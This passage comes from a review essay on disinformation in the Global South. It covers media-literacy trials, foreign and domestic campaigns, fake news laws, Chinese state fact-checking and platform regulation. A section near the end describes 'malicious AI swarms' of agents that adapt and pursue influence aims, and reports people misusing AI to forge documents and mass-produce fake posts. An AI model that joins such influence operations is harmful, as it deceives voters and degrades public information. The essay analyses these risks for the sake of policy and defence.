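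But Indians believed the false headlines more than twice as much as Britons did, and the accuracy prompt worked better in countries that were richer, less corrupt and less collectivist. Arechar and colleagues argue convincingly that a prompt reminds people to use a judgement they already have, so it helps where they can recognise a falsehood but share it without thinking. It helps little where people believe the falsehood or already share carefully. Across countries, the gap between judging and sharing was strongly correlated with the size of the prompt's effect (r = 0.76). The same mechanism therefore seems to operate in all sixteen countries, while the benefit depends on local conditions. The literacy tips had a smaller effect that did not vary significantly between countries, though sixteen countries are too few to rule out some variation.

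These experiments also leave out much of what the book is about. Participants read headlines alone, with no source attached, on a topic chosen because it was the same everywhere. They did not have to decide whether to contradict a relative, and no paid trolls were targeting them. The fact-checking trials showed a correction to everyone assigned to read one, whereas a Filipino with free Facebook and no other data may never see it. The finding that corrections work once people read them supports a general theory of persuasion. But whether people see them at all depends on prices, media ownership and trust, and the book's case studies remain more informative about those conditions than the trials.

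### Training that fades

Media literacy training has a weaker record than fact-checking. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Bihar during the 2019 election, the political scientist Sumitra Badrinathan gave an hour of in-person training to some of 1,224 participants. On average, the training did not make them significantly better at identifying misinformation, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at identifying misinformation that favoured their side. Yet Arechar and colleagues cite earlier work in which brief tips improved people's judgement in both India and the United States, so the evidence from India is mixed.

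For the Sri Lankan study in the LIRNEasia volume, Isuru Samaratunga and Helani Galpaya followed 90 children aged 11 to 14 for a year in three districts, one urban, one rural and one dominated by plantations. A local organisation gave 59 of them a single 60-minute session in Sinhala or Tamil, adapted from Google's *Be Internet Awesome* course, and the other 31 had no training. The researchers held group discussions before and after the session and later interviewed the children at home.

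After six months, trained children said they had ignored chain messages and refused links that promised free data or iPhones. Many had shared what they had learned with friends and relatives. After twelve months they still knew how to make a strong password, but few could recall how to search for an image's origin or compare sources. One child remembered a lesson on fake videos but said, "I don't remember how". Others had gone back to asking friends or trusting their eyes. The children said their schools rarely taught these skills, which gave them little chance to practise.

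This research is qualitative, so it yields no effect size. The untrained children took part at the beginning and at twelve months but not at six, which makes the six-month gains harder to attribute to the session. Some of the gains are also doubtful, because children said they had learned to look for large numbers of likes and comments as a sign that something was genuine, and the Filipino freelancers Tandoc describes earn bonuses for producing those.

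Porter and colleagues note that the effects of corrections also faded in earlier research, most of it on Western samples, so the fading in Sri Lanka does not show that an imported course was wrong for the country. The effects of a single hour of instruction may not last anywhere. Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024) conclude in *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* that governments and charities should use cheap, light interventions immediately before elections and similar events.

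*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments with roughly 2,000 people each in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Common remedies for misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made people more doubtful of true ones. This side effect may matter more where the public already has trouble believing true news, as in the Chilean chapter.

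### Russia, and who decides what matters

Zweig argues that the Kremlin has taken over the language of global justice and uses outlets such as Russia Today to present itself as an anticolonial counterweight to the West. The case studies mostly don't address this. The omission is strange, because if the book is right that colonial rule left lasting distrust, such a campaign would exploit it.

The figure of 80 Russian campaigns out of 189 in Africa comes from the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa* (2024). The centre attributes nearly 60 per cent of the campaigns to foreign states, chiefly Russia, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. As Daily Maverick's *Politics of Propaganda* points out, the centre is part of the US Defense Department and is funded by Congress. The department has its own rivalry with Russia and China, though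 this doesn't make the count wrong.

DFRLab's *The disinformation landscape in West Africa and beyond* (2023) reports that an earlier count by the centre, published in April 2022, the same month as the book, linked 16 of 23 campaigns to Russia. Russia's share fell from 70 to 42 per cent as the total grew from 23 to 189. The two totals may not be comparable, because the centre describes 189 as nearly four times its 2022 figure, but it is about eight times 23.

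Between 2022 and 2024, Ong and Jackson brought together over 100 civil society leaders, technology policy experts and researchers from the Global South. Their paper, *What counter-disinformation funders got wrong* (2026), argues that Northern funders neglect these people's priorities and deepen the inequality between donors and local organisations. Angelo (2026), in *Funders keep missing disinformation’s real battleground*, a Philippine newspaper column on the study, reports that Northern government funding steers researchers towards Russian and Chinese propaganda and away from local politicians' troll networks. A Brazilian participant said that work on foreign propaganda "would probably be 73rd on my list".

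Participants also complained that donors prefer scalable tools over community dialogues and tie grants to election calendars, so organisations lay off staff even after a successful project. This conflicts with the advice from Blair and colleagues. Brief interventions before a vote may be the best value for a funder who wants a measurable effect, but they may also leave nobody employed to deal with later lies.

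Angelo adds a case of foreign influence in the Philippines that is awkward for American funders, because it came from the US government, which pays for work against such influence. In 2024, Reuters revealed that the Pentagon had used at least 300 fake accounts posing as Filipinos to discredit a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine when it was the only one available to most people in the country.

The practitioners' testimony also has limits, because they joined a project designed to challenge Northern leadership of the field and they compete for the grants they criticise. Northern foundations paid for the project, as Ong and Jackson acknowledge. A list of priorities also doesn't measure who spreads which disinformation.

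Much of the apparent contradiction reflects differences between places. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies attributes 19 campaigns in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger to Russia since 2018. In the month after Niger's coup of July 2023, posts about the country on 45 Russian state and Wagner Group channels rose by 6,645 per cent. In East Africa, the centre found that over 60 per cent of campaigns were domestic, including five of the nine in Kenya. Ong and Jackson's participants came from countries including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, the Philippines and South Africa, and a Kenyan and a Malian could give opposite answers and both be right. Newer cases show the same division. YAC News' *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa* (2026) cites a threat report by the AI company Anthropic on a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who forged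 government documents, and on a Kenyan who produced fake grassroots posts in batches of 50.

The number of campaigns is also a poor measure of harm. In Congo, politicians recruited groups to spread false claims that United Nations peacekeepers were arming rebels, and the protests that followed in 2022 left five peacekeepers and more than 30 protesters dead. A minor Russian operation that nobody noticed would count the same in the total. Researchers can only count campaigns they have looked for, and the centre itself calls its total "surely an undercount". If Ong and Jackson are right that donors pay for the study of foreign propaganda, domestic campaigns will be missing from the record more often than foreign ones.

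Foreign and domestic sponsors also work together. In the Central African Republic, Russia has trained local journalists and bloggers who promote the president, and the juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso copy Russian techniques while blaming France for their troubles. The Russian message is effective because of local resentment, which supports the book's emphasis on history. But Russian activity of this kind was already under way four years before the book came out, which strengthens Zweig's criticism.

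South Africa remains a point of disagreement. The centre calls Russia the primary source of disinformation there, while the book's example is the Bell Pottinger scandal. To settle the matter, researchers would need to count domestic and foreign campaigns, searching equally hard for both, and record how many people each one reached.

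## What does the book imply for governing platforms and AI?

Whether falsehoods come mainly from abroad or from a country's own politicians matters greatly for regulation, because a government that pays trolls is poorly suited to policing them. The book's contributors on policy share this concern. They wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their advice concerns platforms, the press and the state. Later writers, including Wasserman, have dealt with generative AI, systems that produce text, images or voices on request.

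### The book on policy

Schiffrin and Cunliffe-Jones review remedies that countries in the South have already tried, usually fact-checking, news literacy and regulation. According to Davison, the two also favor letting the public and governments see how ranking algorithms work, passing laws against the online harassment of journalists, and having the big platforms make payments that governments could spend on local news.

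They argue for regulating companies because platforms earn money from engagement, and outrage produces engagement. Media literacy lessons for users do not change that incentive, and such lessons are scarce anyway. Cunliffe-Jones, Diagne and colleagues (2021), in *Misinformation Policy in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found only limited elements of media literacy in the state-school curricula of seven countries. Schiffrin later compared demand-side remedies, aimed at audiences, with supply-side ones, aimed at those who make and distribute disinformation, in *The Pursuit of Truth* (2023).

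Yet Schiffrin and Cunliffe-Jones consider laws against false content dangerous because authoritarian governments can use them as cover for censorship. Their examples are Malaysia, which passed a "fake news" law in 2018, and Singapore, which followed in 2019. Both governments had long controlled the media. Malaysia's parliament voted to repeal its law in 2019, after a change of government. Singapore's law still lets ministers order corrections or removals. Schiffrin and Cunliffe-Jones do not reject all regulation, and MJRC's *Anya Schiffrin Co-authors Book Chapter on Disinformation in the Global South* quotes them as finding it "heartening" that some democratic governments are trying to weigh free expression against the harm from misinformation.

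Later cases mostly support the warning. According to the LIRNEasia volume, authorities in Nigeria, Kenya and Tanzania have used such laws to silence journalists and activists, and Jordan's cybercrime law of 2023 has discouraged legitimate criticism. Governments can also act against critics without a special law. SSRC's *Southeast Asia's Disinformation Crisis* lists libel, blasphemy, defamation of the monarchy and rules on media ownership among the legal tools that the region's governments have used against critics, so repealing a fake news law removes only one of them. *Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation*, a survey of the newer laws, identifies preventing harm as their central concern. A test of harm is narrower than a test of truth, but it protects speech only if the law defines harm tightly. Jordan's law, for example, leaves "hate speech" open to wide interpretation.

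### When the state takes over fact-checking

Kecheng Fang's chapter on China shows that a state can take over fact-checking as well as law, even though fact-checking looks safer. On 1 January 2020, police in Wuhan announced that they had punished eight people for spreading false information about pneumonia. One of them was Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned former classmates about seven cases of what he took to be SARS.

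Fang studied two sites that published "rumour-debunking" articles about COVID-19. The Joint belongs to the state internet regulator, and Jiao Zhen belongs to the technology company Tencent. He and an assistant coded 751 articles from alternate days between 18 January and 30 June 2020.

| | The Joint | Jiao Zhen |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies, share of cited sources | 63.0% | 20.4% |
| Experts, share of cited sources | 11.2% | 46.2% |
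| Articles that cite only one source | 90.3% | 87.8% |

The Joint and Jiao Zhen both copied the coloured ratings of American fact-checkers such as PolitiFact, but neither explained its methods. Both rated as false every claim that questioned the government's response to the pandemic. When The Joint dismissed the idea that the pandemic had damaged China's foreign relations, its only sources were a government white paper and a vice-minister. Jiao Zhen had more freedom at first. In the first month, 74.3 per cent of its articles were about the virus and how to avoid it. From March onwards, 71.2 per cent were about the government's handling of the pandemic, and these were always favourable. Police had processed 5,511 cases of "fake and harmful information" by 21 February.

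Fang did not recheck each verdict, so his figures cannot show how many were wrong, and many of the medical corrections may have been sound. He also leaves open whether readers believed the verdicts. But the figures do show who had the authority to decide. Chen and Lu (2024), who studied the same practice on Chinese social media, add that the information a government debunks may be unwelcome rather than false.

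*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ethiopia's government, like China's, has adopted the language of fact-checking in its own communications. A platform or donor choosing a partner could ask whether the organisation has ever rated a claim by its own government as false. But the LIRNEasia volume finds that independent Arab fact-checkers often avoid political claims where leaders cannot be challenged, so this test would exclude some honest but frightened people along with the propagandists.

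### The dilemma

Lanuza and Arguelles compare how institutions create incentives for disinformation in eleven Southeast Asian media systems, and explain why one remedy will not suit them all. VERA Files' *Media systems in Southeast Asia vulnerable to some forms of disinformation* reports the view of researchers in the Philippines and Australia that different types of media system are vulnerable to different kinds and sources of disinformation. A rule against covert political advertising might help where politicians hire private operators, but would do little where the government owns the broadcaster. Lanuza and Arguelles also argue that authoritarian states may use disinformation as a pretext for more censorship and security powers. The comparison covers only eleven countries, which differ in much besides their media, so it is hard to say which feature of a system creates which weakness.

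Regulating platforms is difficult because the companies neglect many of these countries, but the governments that could force them to do better may use that power against critics. Facebook was slow to act on hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray conflict, and Scott Timcke and Zara Schroeder write in the LIRNEasia volume that the delay made the violence worse. In Uganda, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts during the 2021 election, and the government then blocked access to the platform, as Schroeder and colleagues recount. The block, a response to Facebook enforcing its rules, deprived Ugandans of every party of a channel.

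Activists tend to fear the state more than they fear companies. *The global majority has its own counter disinformation agenda*, which draws on exchanges with 93 people in the field, finds that they reject top-down legal controls on content and warn against relying on state power. This leaves them dependent on the goodwill of companies, which has become less reliable.

### Wasserman since 2022

Wasserman has continued this work. He led a 2022 report, *Meeting the challenges of information disorder in the Global South*, and edited *WhatsApp in the World* with the anthropologist Sahana Udupa. According to Research ICT Africa's *Beyond content moderation* (2026), he was also principal investigator of the three-year project behind the LIRNEasia volume, which came out on 28 April 2026.

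He wrote the volume's opening chapter with Meli Ncube and Ruhiya Seward. They find self-regulation by platforms inadequate because the companies regulate without a democratic mandate and automated moderation misses cultural nuance. By 2025 many platforms were rolling back fact-checking partnerships and moderation. In January of that year, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The announcement did not end its partnerships elsewhere, but it showed that a company can drop such a programme whenever it likes. Fact-checkers in the South also lost American government money in 2025, when USAID closed. The three authors also see a danger from governments, which are looking for ways to weaken encryption and expand surveillance. They cite a policy paper that Wasserman and Udupa wrote with several colleagues.

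The chapter's preferred compromise is co-regulation, in which the state sets the rules and companies carry them out under independent oversight. Its two models are the European Union's 2018 code of practice on disinformation and the Praia Declaration on Information Integrity, which a regional conference for West Africa and the Sahel adopted in September 2025. The declaration sets principles for protecting information while safeguarding free expression and access to information, and 14 West African ministers signed the accompanying policy framework. The volume's contributors have a stake in the declaration it praises, because their research fed into it. Research ICT Africa, one of the project's partners, also advised on the framework under a UNESCO contract awarded without competition. The principles are sensible, but signing them does not give a regulator staff, money or independence.

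Keeping the overseer independent is the hard part of co-regulation in any country. Ncube, who wrote the volume's conclusion, concedes that co-regulation needs strong institutions and an active civil society, which repressive states lack. It could work where courts can overrule a minister, but elsewhere the supposedly independent overseer may do what the minister wants.

Ncube sets six priorities:

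1. Support independent journalism through lasting funding and fair regulation.
2. Change platforms' incentives, as well as what they carry.
3. Localise moderation and infrastructure, to counter digital colonialism, the critics' term for foreign companies setting the rules and taking the revenue of a country's digital life.
4. Teach media literacy in schools and measure its long-term effects.
5. Strengthen fact-checking networks and connect them with literacy programmes.
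6. Promote local languages and forms of knowledge.

The list has no costs or order of urgency, so it is of limited help to a ministry that can afford only one or two of its items. Timcke and Zara Schroeder are more specific about the companies. They want to tax large digital firms, prevent the concentration of digital power, promote pluralism and ban harmful technologies. They would also let regulators freeze a platform's terms of service when the company changes them to exploit people who cannot easily leave. They see the labour that Northern platforms hire in the South as a source of bargaining power, if governments act together and companies cannot easily move the work to another country.

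A tax has a great advantage over a fake news law because it gives officials no say over any particular post. Schiffrin and Cunliffe-Jones's proposal that platforms pay towards local news has the same advantage. But a government that distributed the money could use it to reward friendly newspapers. An independent fund would reduce that risk, though it would need as much protection from political interference as an independent regulator.

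Wasserman and his co-authors see both risks and benefits in AI. Synthetic material can make people doubt what is real, and fact-checkers struggle to keep up with it. But AI tools also help fact-checkers spot manipulated images and patterns in disinformation networks, if the training data reflect regional languages and cultural references. Wasserman and his colleagues add that trust, perceptions and the legitimacy of local media remain crucial however fast chatbots spread. This fits the 2022 book's view that the causes of disinformation are older than the technology, but it doesn't settle how much difference fluent, easily produced fakes will make.

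### Common standards or local rules?

If local governments abuse their powers, common global standards might protect people better than local rules. A company that applies one public standard everywhere has grounds to refuse a minister who wants a journalist's post removed. A small country could also benefit from rules that a country with a larger market had the power to obtain. And a fair hearing before an independent judge is as valuable in Nairobi as in Brussels.

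Wasserman and his co-authors say that countries cannot simply import regulatory frameworks. Yet the safeguards they themselves demand, such as narrow definitions, transparency and judicial review, are close to universal, and one of their two models comes from Europe. Their objection is strongest when it concerns how rules are applied, because a moderator who knows the standard on incitement but doesn't recognise a local insult will miss the threat. Common standards also give no protection once a government blocks the platform, as Uganda's did.

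The two positions are compatible if common rules limit what states and companies may do to speakers, while local people decide how to recognise harm and whom to ask for a correction. Some duties could apply everywhere without giving repressive governments new powers. For example, rules could require platforms to publish how many moderators they employ for each language and to give independent researchers access to their data. A government could hardly use staffing figures to jail people, though companies may resist the expense.

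### What AI changes

The book's complaint about imported methods applies directly to AI software that detects disinformation. Mandava, P and Bhadra (2025), in *News about Global North considered Truthful!*, trained a fake news classifier on a standard Northern dataset and tested it on Indian news. It missed 482 of 937 false articles, or 51 per cent, and wrongly flagged 285 of 890 true ones. A classifier trained on Indian news and tested on the Northern set missed 90 per cent of the false articles.

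The researchers attribute this to the incentives of those who pay for falsehoods. An Indian client has little reason to fund lies about an American candidate, so Indian stories that mention the United States are more often true. A classifier trained on Indian news learns to treat words about the United States as a sign of truth, and then labels almost everything in a Northern dataset as true. The experiment used a 2020 design, and current AI models may do much better. The datasets also differ in their publishers and subjects, which could account for part of the failure. Still, the researchers counted the same English words in both datasets, so a classifier can apparently fail abroad even when the language stays the same.

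Schroeder and colleagues describe a double asymmetry between English and many African languages. Language models have less data in these languages and perform worse in them, which makes it harder to run a convincing automated campaign. The same shortage of data also weakens moderation, fact-checking and the detection of coordinated accounts. Attackers can hire local speakers, mix languages or use pictures instead, while moderation systems have to handle whatever is posted.

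Their main concern is the "malicious AI swarm", a group of AI agents that keep their identities or roles over time, coordinate, adapt to reactions and pursue, with some autonomy, a shared aim of influence. They place such swarms at the highest of four levels. The last column of this table compares the examples in their paper with these levels.

| Level | How it works | Evidence in Africa |
|---|---|---|
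| AI-assisted content | People use AI to write, translate or vary messages | AI images, video and music promoting Ethiopia's campaign for access to the Red Sea |
| Synthetic personas | People direct many invented identities | Perhaps an AI-aided network on X that supports Rwanda's government |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents change messages and targets with less supervision | No clear evidence |
| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their intermediate aims | None, and the idea is speculative |

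The paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It predicts that mixed teams will come first, with AI supplying volume and translation and people supplying accounts, local knowledge and credibility. The Kenyan producer of fake grassroots posts in Anthropic's threat report fits this description. The lack of evidence is partly reassuring, but poor detection in African languages could be hiding a campaign. Some caution about such warnings is still reasonable, because CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* concludes that the expected surge of deepfakes did not arrive in the 2024 elections, and that cruder fakes still dominated in some Southern countries.

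The two case studies suggest different dangers. In Mali, armed groups, the state and foreign actors compete in a fragmented online debate, and about 68 per cent of the journalists and media workers in one survey feared censorship or censored themselves. Fake citizen reporters could blend in there because so many real ones already post unverified accounts of the war. Ethiopia's government is better organised. It has a "media army", pays activists and influencers, and mobilises supporters abroad. AI could make this operation cheaper. Both case studies are forecasts rather than measurements, and the researchers picked Mali because they thought serious harm was especially likely there.

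Most people in these countries would not encounter a swarm directly. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that 36 per cent of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. Radio was still the most widely used news source across the 38 countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025. But Schroeder and colleagues warn that journalists, politicians and teachers are among the connected minority and may pass on a planted story by radio or word of mouth. By then, any signs that the story was synthetic are gone, and an online correction may never reach the listeners.

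The paper recommends that platforms look for artificial coordination rather than judge whether each claim is true. This partly avoids the dilemma, because no official has to rule on the truth. But genuine activists also coordinate, and a careless system would flag them as fake. Requiring proof that an account belongs to a real person would make fake crowds harder to create, though the researchers insist that people must be able to keep their pseudonyms, since anonymity protects opponents of repressive governments. They also want regional bodies such as the African Union to monitor AI-run campaigns together, which is difficult when member governments run some of the campaigns. Ong and Jackson, whose participants found "tech-first interventions" remote from Southern priorities, give reason to doubt that detection tools should receive most of the funding.

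### An illustration: a voice message in Swahili

Suppose that on the evening before a Kenyan election, an aunt forwards a false voice message in Swahili to the family WhatsApp group. In it, a calm, official-sounding voice says that polling stations in the county will open a day late.

Moderation can do little at this point. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so the company cannot listen to the recording in transit, even if it employs moderators who speak Swahili. It can limit forwarding and respond if a member of the group reports the message. Swahili-speaking moderators would be more useful if the clip were posted on a public Facebook page.

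A label saying AI made the voice would help only if the voice-cloning service had marked the file and WhatsApp displayed the mark. The maker could avoid the mark by using software that doesn't add one, or by playing the clip aloud and recording it on a second phone. If a human actor recorded the message, it would have no AI label, and relatives used to seeing labels might trust it more because of that.

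Fact-checking has a better chance. A cousin could send the clip to a fact-checker, who could phone the electoral commission and reply in Swahili that night. Somebody must then post the reply in the group, but the Kenyans Mudavadi and Tully interviewed hesitated to correct their relatives. Sharing the commission's denial may be easier than telling an aunt she is wrong. A local radio station could also broadcast the denial to people who are not on WhatsApp, if it had not already repeated the rumour.

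Legal action is the slowest response. If police enforced a broad fake news law, the first person they found would be the aunt, who believed the message. To find who made it, they might demand that encrypted services be able to identify where a viral message began, as India does, which would weaken everyone's privacy. A narrow law against deceiving voters about when to vote, overseen by a judge, could punish whoever made or paid for the recording. That would perhaps discourage similar recordings, but it would come too late for any relative who had already stayed at home.
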